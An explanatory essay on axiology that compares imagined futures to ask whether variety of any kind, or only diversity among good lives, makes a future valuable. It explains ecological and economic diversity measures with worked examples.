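# Generic variety or humanly valued diversity: what makes a varied future good

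## Generic variety and humanly valued diversity: the question and five test worlds

People who think about the very long-run future disagree about what would make it good. A common answer is variety, because a future full of different things, different ways of living and constant change seems better than a uniform one. This is a claim in axiology, the part of moral philosophy about what is good and how to compare outcomes. It covers two quite different beliefs, since some people mean variety of any kind and others mean variety among things worth having, such as conscious lives that go well.

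Generic variety is difference among things, whether or not the things or the differences are worth having. A heap of gravel in which no two stones match has a lot of it. Humanly valued diversity is difference among things that are good by standards humans hold on reflection. A shelf of good books and a city where people live well in many ways both have it. They also have generic variety, so people who praise variety seldom have to say which kind they mean. Separating the two kinds requires imagined cases.

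### Five futures of equal size

Suppose five possible futures use the same amount of matter and energy and last equally long. The futures that contain lives all contain the same vast number of them.

Noise is a world of matter in patterns that never repeat, with no one in it. The name comes from *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and ethics. He compares giving up every standard of value to sweeping wood shavings into a heap, "with every pattern of wood as good as any other". He calls what remains "perfect noise".

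In Copies, everyone lives the same excellent life, with the same body, character and events. The philosopher William MacAskill compares a world like this with a varied one in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft for the research group Forethought. Yudkowsky describes a version with a single mind, which shares nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition, and so replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time.

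Unfelt Invention is a world of unconscious machines that keep producing new and intricate things. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how it could arise. Some people "upload", or run their minds on computers. They find it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialised module, then language, and finally decisions. Those who insist on keeping a whole mind are less efficient and lose out. The process could end in a society more intricate than any today, with great wealth and "nobody there to benefit from it". Bostrom raises this as a possibility, not a prediction, to shake the confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. In another version, quoted by Raemon (2022) in *Takeoff & Takeover*, he calls such a society "A Disneyland with no children". Yudkowsky similarly imagines a machine that makes genuine discoveries but experiences none of them. He does not know whether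 such a machine is possible, but the test world assumes that it is.

In Strange Lives, conscious beings flourish in many different ways, none of which humans could share. Yudkowsky pictures a galactic civilisation whose members trade in unimaginable goods and whose life stories he could never follow, and he counts that as the future going right.

Many Lives is a world with a wide range of lives that humans would recognise as excellent. Its people differ in body, temperament, interests and accomplishments, and hardly anyone has a near-duplicate. In MacAskill's version, all the lives are very good, and the best are only modestly better than the worst.

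| World | Much difference among its contents | Conscious lives that go well | Lives humans would recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes | No | No |
| Copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unfelt Invention | Yes | No | No |
| Strange Lives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many Lives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Value in itself and value for someone

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, while instrumental value is the value it has because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "for its own sake" and "in its own right" among other phrases for intrinsic value. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) gives the example of a varied set of tools. The variety helps someone finish a complicated job, and if the finished job is all that matters, the variety has only instrumental value.

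Diversity is an odd candidate for intrinsic value because no single object has it. A frog alone has no diversity, unless one looks inside it at, say, the microbes in its gut, but a frog and a human together have some. Baum and Owe therefore treat the collection as an object, which they call a "group object", and ask what value it has.

A person might prefer Many Lives to Copies because varied people learn from one another and are less likely to all make the same mistake. Those reasons are instrumental, and the set-up removes them: each world is a complete history, and the life in Copies is excellent from start to finish, however it came to be so. Anyone who still prefers Many Lives needs another reason. MacAskill concedes that they may be mistakenly crediting variety itself with the value of its usual effects, though he doubts that this explains all of the preference. The Cosmos Institute's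 *Optimization and its Discontents*, a reply to MacAskill from an organisation that trains and funds technologists, accepts that varied lives are better than copies, but it treats variety as the condition under which people discover what is worth wanting, not as an end in itself. A reader who finds that persuasive may suspect that Copies, as described, assumes too much, because someone must already have worked out which life is excellent.

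Welfare is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. On a hedonist theory, only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts. On a desire theory, getting what one wants counts. An objective list may include knowledge or friendship, regardless of how the person feels about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe in *No Easy Eutopia* that the three give much the same practical advice today but could give different advice once people can design minds. A being in permanent bliss, with no friends and no understanding of anything, has very high welfare on a hedonist theory and may have low welfare on an objective list theory. The life in Copies therefore has to be excellent on whichever theory the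 reader accepts. Otherwise, readers could mistake an objection to bliss machines for an objection to repetition.

Noise contains no welfare, since there is nobody whose life could go well or badly. Unfelt Invention is less clear-cut, because its machines pursue and achieve goals, and a desire theorist who thought that wanting requires no consciousness might say they have welfare. Bostrom expects that most people would value such complex systems only if they thought the systems were capable of conscious experience. For this test world, welfare is assumed to require consciousness, so that the world can be used to examine variety without welfare.

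### Three claims about variety

Someone who says that a good future is a varied one may be making any of these claims:

- Variety is the whole measure of a future.
- Variety is one good among several, and adds something wherever it occurs.
- Variety matters only among good things.

Someone who thinks generic variety is the whole measure of a good future cannot rank Many Lives above Noise. Noise contains at least as many differences, and probably more, because living things impose repetition on matter. A body needs millions of cells that work alike, memory has to keep its contents, and a language is useful only if other people use the same words in the same way. Noise has none of these constraints. She could reasonably reply that the differences between clouds of dust are trivial, while the differences between people are not. But that reply selects differences by their worth, and generic variety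 is supposed to count them without regard to worth.

She might look for a better measure than bare difference. Some measures of complexity give random patterns a low score, so perhaps she should count organised complexity or the steady arrival of new structures. That could solve the problem of Noise, but not that of Unfelt Invention, whose products are highly organised and new. If she measures only structure and novelty, she has no evident reason to place that world below Many Lives, and may have to place it above.

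The choice between Copies and Unfelt Invention is starker. Anyone who values only variety must choose the machines of Unfelt Invention. Anyone who thinks variety matters only among good things will choose Copies, because it contains good lives, however monotonous the world is as a whole, while the world of machines contains nothing good for variety to improve. For those who treat variety as one good among several, the answer depends on how much weight they give it.

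The comparison between Copies and Many Lives gets the most attention. It separates people who give variety some weight of its own from people who only add up welfare. The second group must call the two worlds equal if the lives are equally good, and must prefer Copies if the repeated life is even slightly better than the average life in Many Lives. But believers in generic variety and believers in humanly valued diversity both choose Many Lives, so a strong preference for it over Copies is no evidence for generic variety over humanly valued diversity.

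The second and third claims differ on whether Noise is better than an equally lifeless universe in which one crystal pattern repeats forever. Noise is at least slightly better if variety is good wherever it occurs, as on the second claim, but not if variety matters only among good things, as on the third. Baum and Owe favor the second claim. They imagine a capsule that will outlast the rest of the universe and has room for three objects. Nobody knows anything about the available objects except that they come in different kinds. Baum and Owe would rather the capsule held three different kinds of object than three objects of the same kind, although no one will ever see them. But they set aside the idea that diversity is the only intrinsic value. When they ask how best to arrange the whole cosmos, one of them uses diversity only to break ties between arrangements that are equally good in other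 respects, and the other gives it a small weight. Neither approach gives much support for trading Many Lives for Noise.

MacAskill is closer to the third claim. The Forethought draft refers to "variety worth having" and relies on considered judgements about value to determine which variety that is. One might object that variety is not intrinsically valuable if it matters only among good things, and Baum and Owe accept that a value which depends on a thing's surroundings is not intrinsic to the thing. Their notion of a group object offers an answer, because the goodness of the lives in a collection is part of the collection, not its surroundings. The collection can therefore have intrinsic value because its members are both good and different, even if difference alone has none.

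### Two readings of "humanly valued"

"Humanly valued" could mean good by human standards or similar to humans. The definition above uses the first meaning, so Strange Lives can count as humanly valued even though its lives are unlike human ones.

In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky explains how lives that humans could not share might still be good by human standards. An alien civilisation could at first look bizarre and seem to contain little worth caring about, but people who understood it properly might find "a galaxy no less to be valued than our own". He points out that humans have repeatedly found the ways of strangers confusing or repugnant, then learned that the strangers had good things of their own. Similarly, whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to Bostrom to make no fundamental moral difference.

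Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, would count a future of weird artificial and alien minds, all having their own sort of fun, as a win. He separates narrow wishes, such as his own for vanilla ice cream, from inclusive ones, such as the wish that alien minds should enjoy the satisfaction of their alien desires. The inclusive wishes are still human wishes. A person may hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, but the ant queen may not hope the same for the person. A standard that comes from humans can therefore favour beings who are nothing like them. Soares also cares whether an art gallery is empty or has someone in it to appreciate the art, which is close to the difference between Unfelt Invention and Strange Lives.

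Some people care about more than whether lives are good by human standards. A self-described human-centric "chauvinist" commenting on Soares's post asked why selfish desires should matter less than inclusive ones. Someone with that view could rank Many Lives above Strange Lives even if everyone in both worlds did equally well. Someone who asks only whether the lives are good by human standards would have no reason to. People can also welcome Strange Lives without expecting them. Yudkowsky argues that a future that inherited nothing from human values would be dull, not wonderfully alien.

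The first reading has its own difficulty, which comes from the words "on reflection". Yudkowsky means what people would come to value if they knew more, thought longer and changed themselves in ways they believed to be right. No one has carried out that exercise, and people might not all reach the same values. Another commenter under Soares's post described acquaintances whose reflection had led them to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. They endorsed the result, but the commenter was horrified by how they had reached it. If careful people disagree in this way, some of them may sincerely judge Copies to be the best of the five worlds, and there will be no single ranking by "human standards".

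### Why the choice could become practical

A monoculture, in its pure form, is a future that consists almost wholly of copies of one life or experience, however good. Writers on the far future also talk of "tiling" the universe with such copies, and Baum and Owe explain the reasoning. If some arrangement of atoms yields more wellbeing for its size than any other, repeating it everywhere may produce the most wellbeing overall.

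No society has had to make this choice. MacAskill notes in the Forethought draft that when institutions have tried to enforce uniformity, people's welfare has tended to fall too, so there was no welfare gain to weigh against the lost variety. Digital minds could change that. If a conscious mind can run as a computer program, people could search through many designs for the one that produces the most welfare from given resources, then run exact copies of it in enormous numbers. Whether any program could be conscious remains an open question.

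Copying would also be fast. Bostrom points out that an uploaded mind's "offspring" would be identical to the original and would need no childhood, so the population might double in days or less. In his outsourcing story, modules also face pressure to become alike without any central plan, because those that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are vast numbers of digital beings, they will probably far outnumber biological ones.

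Moorhouse and MacAskill include the "wrong similarity/diversity tradeoff" among the errors that a rich and peaceful civilisation could make without noticing. If diversity matters morally, a future of identical, optimised lives could lose almost all the value it might have had. If only total welfare counts, a civilisation that chose Many Lives would make the opposite mistake by spending most of its resources on lives that yield less welfare than the best design would.

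## Counting kinds: number, evenness and difference

Ranking futures by variety requires a way to tell which of two is more varied. Ecologists and economists have worked on this problem for decades, usually with species in mind. Their formulas work for any collection that can be sorted into kinds, including lives.

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) compares how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" and finds the same three properties behind those uses. Stirling calls the number of kinds "variety", which is much narrower than what most people mean by the word. "Balance" is how evenly the members of a collection are spread across those kinds, and "disparity" is how different the kinds are. An increase in any of these makes a collection more diverse if the other two stay the same.

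Neither number, evenness nor difference is enough on its own to measure diversity. Stirling points out that twenty varieties of beetle are less diverse than a slightly smaller set of insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that gets equal shares from three sources that are more alike.

Disparity also affects the count, because someone has to decide how different two things must be to be separate kinds. Renewable energy is one kind of power, or at least six if wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas count separately. Similarly, two people with different careers might count as living two kinds of life, but two people who differ only in what they eat for breakfast probably should not.

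### Number and evenness

Suppose a civilisation contains ten kinds of life. In one version, each kind makes up 10% of the population. In another, one kind makes up 91% and each of the other nine makes up 1%. A simple count gives ten both times, although the second version is close to a monoculture.

Hill numbers are a family of measures that take the shares into account. They are named after the ecologist whose *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) presents them as a continuum of measures that differ only in how much the rarer species count. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the kinds, the Hill number of order q is

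D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

The person using the formula chooses q, which can be zero or any positive number. At q = 0 every share becomes 1, so the formula counts the kinds. As q rises, rare kinds matter less.

At q = 2 the formula gives the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares. That sum, known as Simpson's concentration, is the probability that two randomly chosen members belong to the same kind. When ten kinds have equal shares, the sum is 0.1 and its reciprocal is 10. In the lopsided population, the sum is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829 and its reciprocal is about 1.21.

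The formula is undefined at q = 1, because the exponent would be one divided by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches e^H. Here H is Shannon entropy, the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the kinds. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the kind of a randomly chosen member. For the lopsided population H is about 0.50, which gives a Hill number of about 1.65. For equal shares H is ln(10), which gives 10 again.

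These results are effective numbers, meaning the number of equally common, wholly distinct kinds that would give the same diversity score. At q = 2, the lopsided population is therefore about as diverse as a population with 1.21 such kinds.

Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), explains why the conversion to effective numbers matters. Most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as a community of eight. Shannon entropy, calculated with logarithms to base two, rises only from 3 to 4 between the smaller community and the larger, while the effective number doubles from 8 to 16. Jost compares mistaking entropy for diversity to putting a sphere's radius into an equation that calls for its volume.

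The choice of q depends on what someone wants from diversity. A person who only wants every way of life to survive somewhere can use q = 0 and accept a nearly uniform world with nine small reserves. A person who worries about monoculture will want a higher q, because at q = 0 the score stays at ten however small the reserves become.

The choice of q can also change how real communities rank. In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold describe a Caribbean coral reef surveyed in 1996 and 2005. The later survey found three fewer species, but the remaining species had more even shares. At q = 1 and above, the reef had gained the equivalent of two or three species. Among sixteen sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, at least 53 of the 120 pairs switch order as q varies. Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting the score against q, a curve they call a diversity profile.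 If one community's curve is higher than another's everywhere, that community is more diverse at every value of q.

### Adding similarity

Hill numbers treat any two kinds as having nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold complain that six species of barnacle therefore count as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. The score also depends heavily on where people draw the lines between kinds. Jost shows that counting the males and females of every species as separate species doubles the effective number at every q. He considers this the right behaviour for a diversity measure, and it is when the kinds are wholly distinct. But it also means that anyone could double a civilisation's measured diversity by dividing otherwise identical lives according to a trivial detail.

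Leinster and Cobbold add a table of similarities between kinds, with 0 for kinds that have nothing in common and 1 for identical kinds. Their calculation starts with how ordinary each kind is, meaning how similar one of its members is, on average, to a randomly chosen member of the whole collection. If the kinds have ordinariness a₁, a₂ and so on, the effective number is

D = (p₁ × a₁^(q−1) + p₂ × a₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q))

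When the kinds have nothing in common, each kind's ordinariness is its own share, and the formula gives the Hill number. For every value of q, the score is one divided by the kinds' ordinariness if they are all equally ordinary.

Suppose ten equally common kinds of life differ only in details, so that the similarity between any two is 0.9. A randomly chosen life has a 10% chance of being the same kind as a given life and a 90% chance of being a different kind with similarity 0.9. The ordinariness of each kind is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the effective number is 1/0.91, or about 1.10. Two equally common kinds with nothing in common have an effective number of 2, so they now rank above the ten similar kinds, reversing the order given by the simple count.

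| Collection | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wholly different kinds, equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten wholly different kinds, one at 91% and nine at 1% | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Ten kinds with pairwise similarity 0.9, equal shares | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Two wholly different kinds, equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding more kinds that are very similar to the existing ones barely raises the effective number. A million equally common kinds with pairwise similarity 0.9 have an effective number of about 1.11. Copies has an effective number of exactly 1, no matter how many people live in it, because identical kinds count as one.

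Accounting for similarity reversed a ranking in Leinster and Cobbold's analysis of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as wholly different, the canopy butterflies in one subfamily were at least as diverse as those in the understorey at every q. When they set the similarity between species of the same genus at 0.5, the understorey was more diverse for q above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. They admit that 0.5 was arbitrary, but point out that ignoring similarity amounts to setting it at 0, which is less realistic.

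Stirling's own formula also combines shares with differences, by multiplying the distance between each pair of kinds by both their shares and adding up the results. If distance is one minus similarity, the ten similar kinds score 0.045 and the two wholly different kinds score 0.25, which is the same order as Leinster and Cobbold's. Stirling also lets the user change how strongly distances and shares affect the result, because he doubts that there is a single correct way to combine the three properties in an index.

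### Building diversity from distances

In *On Diversity* (1992), the economist Martin Weitzman built a measure entirely from the distances between pairs of items, without using their shares of the collection. A new item adds diversity according to how far it is from its nearest relative in the collection.

Take three species, A, B and C, and let the distance between two species be the time since their lineages separated. A and B separated 1 million years ago, and their shared lineage separated from C's 4 million years ago. The group separated from its nearest outside relative 10 million years ago.

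C alone scores 10, the length of its lineage since the group began. Adding A brings 4 more, because A's nearest relative in the collection is C. Adding B then brings only 1 more, because A is already there. The total of 15 is the combined length of the branches on the three species' family tree: a trunk of 6, a branch of 4 leading to C, a shared branch of 3 leading towards A and B, and separate branches of 1 each to A and B. Losing B would lower the total by 1, losing C by 4, and losing both A and B by 5, because their shared branch would go too.

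Distances do not always fit a tree so neatly, and the order in which one adds the items can then change the total. Weitzman's general rule handles this by taking the largest total:

V(S) = the largest value, over all items i in S, of V(S without i) + the distance from i to its nearest relative in the rest of S

*The Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2001) gives a simpler way to work it out. The method removes the item with the closest neighbour, using the next-closest neighbours to break ties, and records the distance between that item and its closest neighbour. It repeats this until one item remains, then adds up the distances. For the three species this gives 1 + 4 = 5. The remaining 10 is the score of a single species, which Bossert and colleagues set at zero.

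Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied the measure to the world's fifteen species of crane, using genetic distances. Experts put the whooping crane's chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years at 35%, against 1% for the sandhill crane. But the whooping crane has a relative 29 units away, while the sandhill crane's closest relative is 114 units away. A small increase in the sandhill crane's chance of survival would therefore add more than twice as much expected diversity as the same increase for the whooping crane.

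That result may seem perverse to people who love whooping cranes. Weitzman answers that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of "diversity" often mean that it is beautiful, majestic or inspiring. He accepts that these qualities matter, but he counts them separately from diversity. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) describes his later ranking for deciding which species should board an ark. The ranking has one term for how distinctive a species is and another for its special utility, such as the cuteness of pandas or the usefulness of goats.

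### Scoring Noise and Many Lives

Each of these formulas gives an exact answer once someone supplies the kinds, shares and similarities it requires, but the resulting ranking of the test worlds can be very odd. Suppose we take a million equal pieces of matter from Noise and a million from Many Lives, with one person in each piece from Many Lives, and measure similarity by how the matter is arranged. Because bodies share a great deal of structure, we might set the average similarity between two pieces at 0.6 within Many Lives and only 0.2 within Noise. Both figures are invented, and for simplicity every pair within a world has the same similarity, except that the Hill numbers treat a few near-duplicate people as one kind.

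| Measure | Noise | Many Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number, any q | 1,000,000 | Less than 1,000,000 |
| Leinster and Cobbold, any q | About 5 | About 1.7 |
| Stirling's sum over pairs | About 0.4 | About 0.2 |
| Weitzman | About 800,000 | About 400,000 |

Noise scores highest on every measure. Its Hill number is the maximum possible for a million pieces, so any arrangement of people could at best equal it on that measure.

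Someone who finds differences between lumps of matter trivial could compare temperaments, friendships and accomplishments instead. Then all the pieces of Noise count as the same, because none has any of these. Noise has an effective number of 1, far below that of Many Lives.

Leinster and Cobbold would accept this change. They write that "diversity is subjective", because it depends on which characteristics someone considers important. Two strains of malaria parasite look almost identical across the whole genome, but a researcher who studies how the parasites provoke the immune system should compare only the genes involved, where the strains differ much more. Her choice of genes follows from her research purpose, whereas a person who compares futures by temperament and friendship relies on a view about what matters in a life, which no formula for diversity contains. Bossert, Pattanaik and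 Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, likewise argue that a ranking by diversity must start from some notion of similarity, and warn against treating the ranking as a measure of how desirable the options are.

Diversity may not be good even when it is measured by humanly important features. Suppose everyone in Many Lives were replaced by someone whose life is miserable, and the new lives differed from one another exactly as much as the old ones did. People would suffer from a million different griefs and failures, but every score would stay the same, because the number of kinds, their shares and the similarities between them would not have changed.

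Stirling deals with this by valuing the elements of a system separately. He takes a system's total value to be the value of its elements plus the value of its diversity and of other properties of the whole. He had energy supplies and landscapes in mind, but the sum can also describe someone who treats variety as one good among several. Suppose the lives in Many Lives are worth E in total and the pieces of Noise are worth nothing, and the person multiplies the diversity scores, 0.2 for Many Lives and 0.4 for Noise, by some weight. Noise has the higher total if the weight exceeds 5E. With a smaller weight, Many Lives has the higher total, but Noise still gets some credit for its diversity.

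Someone who thinks variety matters only among good things could not use this sum as it stands. She could count only the differences between good lives, but she would first have to decide which lives are good and how much each difference between them matters. Nehring and Puppe (2003) approach the second question by giving weights to features instead of starting from distances.

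## Weighing attributes: which differences matter

Someone who values generic variety may distrust weighting features, because the weights could reflect judgements about what matters. She might try to avoid such judgements by counting all features equally. The more features two objects shared, the more similar they would be, and a collection would be diverse if its members shared few features.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if we measure similarity by counting shared attributes, and give every attribute equal weight, any two things are equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it would make a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The philosopher Blumson examines the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

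### The ugly duckling theorem on three objects

Given a crystal, a violinist and a nurse, most people would say that the violinist and the nurse are the most alike. To avoid favouring any feature, we can count every possible grouping of the three as a property, namely belonging to that group. There are eight groupings: the empty one, three with one member, three with two members, and one with all three.

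The violinist and the nurse belong together to exactly two groups, the one containing only them and the one containing all three. The same is true of the crystal and the nurse, and of the crystal and the violinist. For any pair, two other groups contain the first but not the second, two contain the second but not the first, and two contain neither, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other.

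The same thing happens with any number of objects. If there are n of them, there are 2^n groupings. For any two objects, 2^(n−2) groupings contain both, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out. Another 2^(n−2) contain only the first, and another 2^(n−2) contain only the second. If each grouping counts as a property, and similarity is the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has, then the similarity of every pair is one third.

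Anyone who excludes the group consisting of the crystal and the nurse gives it a weight of zero. The obvious reason to exclude it is that it doesn't correspond to a real property, since its members have in common only that each is a crystal or a nurse.

She might instead start from a short list of plain features, such as being alive and making music, and exclude compounds of them. The result depends on which features she treats as plain. Let "match" mean that an object is either both alive and musical or neither.

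| Object | Alive | Makes music | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | No | No | Yes |
| Violinist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |

The crystal differs from the nurse in one of the first two columns and from the violinist in both. If we use "alive" and "match" instead, the crystal differs from the violinist in one column and from the nurse in both. The two pairs of columns contain the same information, since any two columns determine the third. "Match" is plainly a contrived feature, but we can't tell that by counting differences.

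### Can nature supply the weights?

Many philosophers reply that the world itself contains some groupings and not others, and that science discovers which. They call the properties that define these groupings "sparse". David Lewis gave the charges and masses of particles as examples. If sparse properties exist, we can drop crystal-or-nurse without consulting anyone's preferences.

Blumson doubts that a list is enough. The properties in fundamental physics are too far removed from everyday objects, because a violinist and a nurse do not resemble each other in the charge of their particles. A longer list needs rules for what may go on it, and some well-known rules fail badly. David Armstrong's rules allow "red and round", provided that something is both, but forbid "red or round". Suppose that red and round are real properties and that a tomato has both. Then "red and round" is also a real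 property. But being red is equivalent to being "red, or red and round", which joins two real properties with "or". The rules forbid that unless the two are the same property, so "red" must be the same property as "red and round". By the same argument, so must "round", which makes red and round one property. In the same way, every object ends up with a single property that no different object shares, so the similarity of any two different objects is zero instead of one third.

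Blumson therefore keeps all the properties and gives them different weights. On his proposal, "red and round" weighs at least as much as "red", and "red or round" weighs no more than "red". "Red or orange" can weigh more than "yellow or purple", because red things look rather like orange things. He does not decide whether the weights measure how natural a property is, as Lewis believed, or how important it is to someone, as Nelson Goodman believed.

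If Lewis is right, similarity is objective, and a person could measure variety without first asking what is good. Watanabe's theorem shows that similarity needs weights, but not that the weights have to be values.

Natural weights may still be little help to someone who wants a varied future. A crystal's lattice is an excellent example of a natural property, since it is sharply defined and explains much of the crystal's behavior. Friendship is vague, and physics textbooks don't mention it. Chemists and psychologists also disagree about where the variety is. A chemist finds that the people in a city have bodies of much the same composition, while a psychologist finds many differences among them. Both describe real differences, so someone who prefers the psychologist's list for judging futures needs a reason, and neither science provides one.

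### Adding up attributes

The economists Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, accept from the start that attributes need weights, and ask whether they can help Noah to work out his preferences. An attribute weight is the value assigned to having a given feature present somewhere in a collection. The diversity of a collection is the sum of the weights of all the attributes that at least one member has:

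v(S) = the sum of λ(A), over every attribute A that some member of S has

Here S is the collection, and λ(A) ≥ 0 is the weight of attribute A. Each attribute counts once, no matter how many members have it.

In their handbook chapter *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe illustrate the formula with whales, rhinos and sharks. Suppose, using numbers invented here, that each species gets 5 points for the features that define it and 3 more for being a mammal or a fish. Every species then scores 8 alone. A whale and a shark together score 16, but a whale and a rhino score only 13, because being a mammal counts once. The diversity of a pair is the sum of their separate scores minus the weight of what they share.

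In this theory an attribute is the group of objects that have it, so the possible attributes are Watanabe's groupings without the empty one. If they all have a weight of 1, any one of the crystal, the violinist and the nurse scores 4, any two score 6, and all three score 7. With n objects in the universe, a collection of s of them scores 2^n − 2^(n−s), so under equal weights the measure of diversity depends only on how many objects the collection contains.

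Nehring and Puppe prove that Weitzman's method of adding up distances to the nearest relative is correct exactly when the attributes are nested like the branches of a family tree, so that whenever two attributes overlap, one lies entirely inside the other. "Mammal" and "ocean-living" are not nested, because whales are both, rhinos are mammals that live on land, and sharks live in the ocean but are not mammals.

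Human lives overlap in many such ways, and when they do, the differences between pairs are not enough to determine how diverse a group is. Nehring and Puppe show this with strings of zeros and ones, which we can read as people with or without certain traits. Suppose the traits are having children, making music, travelling and practising a religion. Ann has none of them. Ben travels and practises a religion, and Cleo has children and travels. A fourth person, Dan, either makes music and travels, or has children and practises a religion. In both versions, every two people differ in exactly two traits, so a measure that uses only pairwise differences must give both groups the same score. But if having a trait and lacking it each have a weight of 1, counted once per group, the first group scores 8 and the second 7, because nobody in the second makes music.

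### Recovering weights from judgements

Few people could write down their weights, but they may be able to say how diverse they find particular collections. Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, give a formula that turns a complete set of such scores into weights, and show that only one set of weights fits. For two objects it takes three subtractions:

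- weight of what only x has = v(x and y) − v(y)
- weight of what only y has = v(x and y) − v(x)
- weight of what both have = v(x) + v(y) − v(x and y)

Suppose someone values a pianist's life at 5, a violinist's life at 5, and the two together at 7. Her scores imply a weight of 2 on what is special to each life and 3 on what they share, presumably music, even if she has never thought about weights.

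This calculation produces weights from any scores, provided that the empty collection scores zero, but some of the weights may be negative. Nehring and Puppe identify the conditions that prevent this. An extra object must never lower the score, and it must never add more to the score of a larger collection than to that of a smaller one contained in it. The second condition, known as submodularity, reflects the idea that it gets harder to add something new as a collection grows. With more than two objects, a stronger version of it has to hold for any number of overlapping collections at once. Together, the first condition and this stronger version of the second are necessary and sufficient for no weight to be negative.

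They also derive the theory from choices under uncertainty. Under their axiom, one policy is at least as good as another if it gives every attribute at least as high a chance of surviving. For someone who ranks risky policies by expected value, accepting this axiom amounts to giving every attribute a non-negative weight.

The axiom is reasonable for Noah, who would be glad to save any feature of any animal, but much less reasonable when the attributes are features of lives. A new form of torture is also an attribute, and a policy is no better for making it more likely to survive. The theory allows it a weight of zero but not a negative weight, so a future with a hundred kinds of torture scores no worse than the same future without them. Anyone who uses attribute weights to judge futures has to count suffering separately.

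The number of judgements is another problem. Ten objects have 1,023 possible attributes, and twenty have over a million. Nehring and Puppe deal with this by deciding in advance which attributes could matter. "Weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" could count, but "weighs an odd number of grams" could not. If "mammal" and "ocean-living" count, "ocean-living mammal" may count too, but "mammal or ocean-living" is artificial and does not. With ten yes-or-no traits, restrictions of this kind reduce the number of possible attributes from 2^1024 − 1 to 59,049. This decision also excludes contrived attributes like crystal-or-nurse.

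### Crystals against lives

Take three crystals with different lattices and two lives, one with friendship and one with discovery. Suppose the three lattices, friendship and discovery are the only attributes that count, and the last two each have a weight of 1.

| Weight of each lattice | Three crystals | Two lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking even when the objects and the formula stay the same. If all attributes have equal weight, the crystals are more diverse than the lives. If lattices are given no weight, the crystals score 0 and the lives still score 2.

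When all attributes have equal weight, the result depends on how many are listed for each side. The lives in the first row surely also differ in language and temperament, and adding those two attributes would put them ahead by 4 to 3. Someone else could then add the colour and hardness of the crystals, and both lists could be extended without end.

Even a small weight on lattices can put Noise ahead of Many Lives. If each new arrangement of atoms is worth a thousandth as much as friendship, 2,001 arrangements outscore the two lives, and Noise contains far more. To keep Many Lives ahead of any quantity of Noise, we must give arrangements no weight, or make each new one count for so much less than the last that their total stays below some ceiling.

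Because each attribute counts once, the theory also gives no reason to object to a near-monoculture. One friendship in all of history adds friendship's full weight, even if everyone else lives the same solitary life. Nehring and Puppe suggest fixing this by drawing k members of the collection at random, with replacement, and taking the average diversity of such samples. If a proportion p of the members have an attribute, it then contributes its weight multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^k.

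In the earlier example of ten kinds of life, one kind makes up 91% of the population and the others 1% each. If the kinds have nothing in common and each has a weight of 1, this lopsided population scores about 1.9 with samples of ten lives, while an even one scores about 6.5. With samples of a hundred, the scores are about 6.7 and 10. The sample could represent what a traveller has time to see, or the individuals that happen to survive. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained what the parameter q in the Hill numbers represents. Sample size plays a similar role to q, and its meaning is clear.

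### Art and its audience

Non-negative weights also mean that two collections combined never score more than the sum of their separate scores. Every attribute of the combined collection comes from at least one of the two. The combined score counts that attribute once, while the sum counts it twice if both collections have it.

Some valuable things, such as Soares's art gallery with a visitor in it, do not behave like this. Suppose that art with no audience is worth 0, an audience with no art is worth 1, and both together are worth 2. The parts add up to only 1, so no set of non-negative weights can give the whole a value of 2. The subtractions above give 1 for what only the art has, 2 for what only the audience has, and −1 for what both have. These add up to 2, but the −1 implies that art and people share some feature that makes the world worse, which people who value galleries don't believe.

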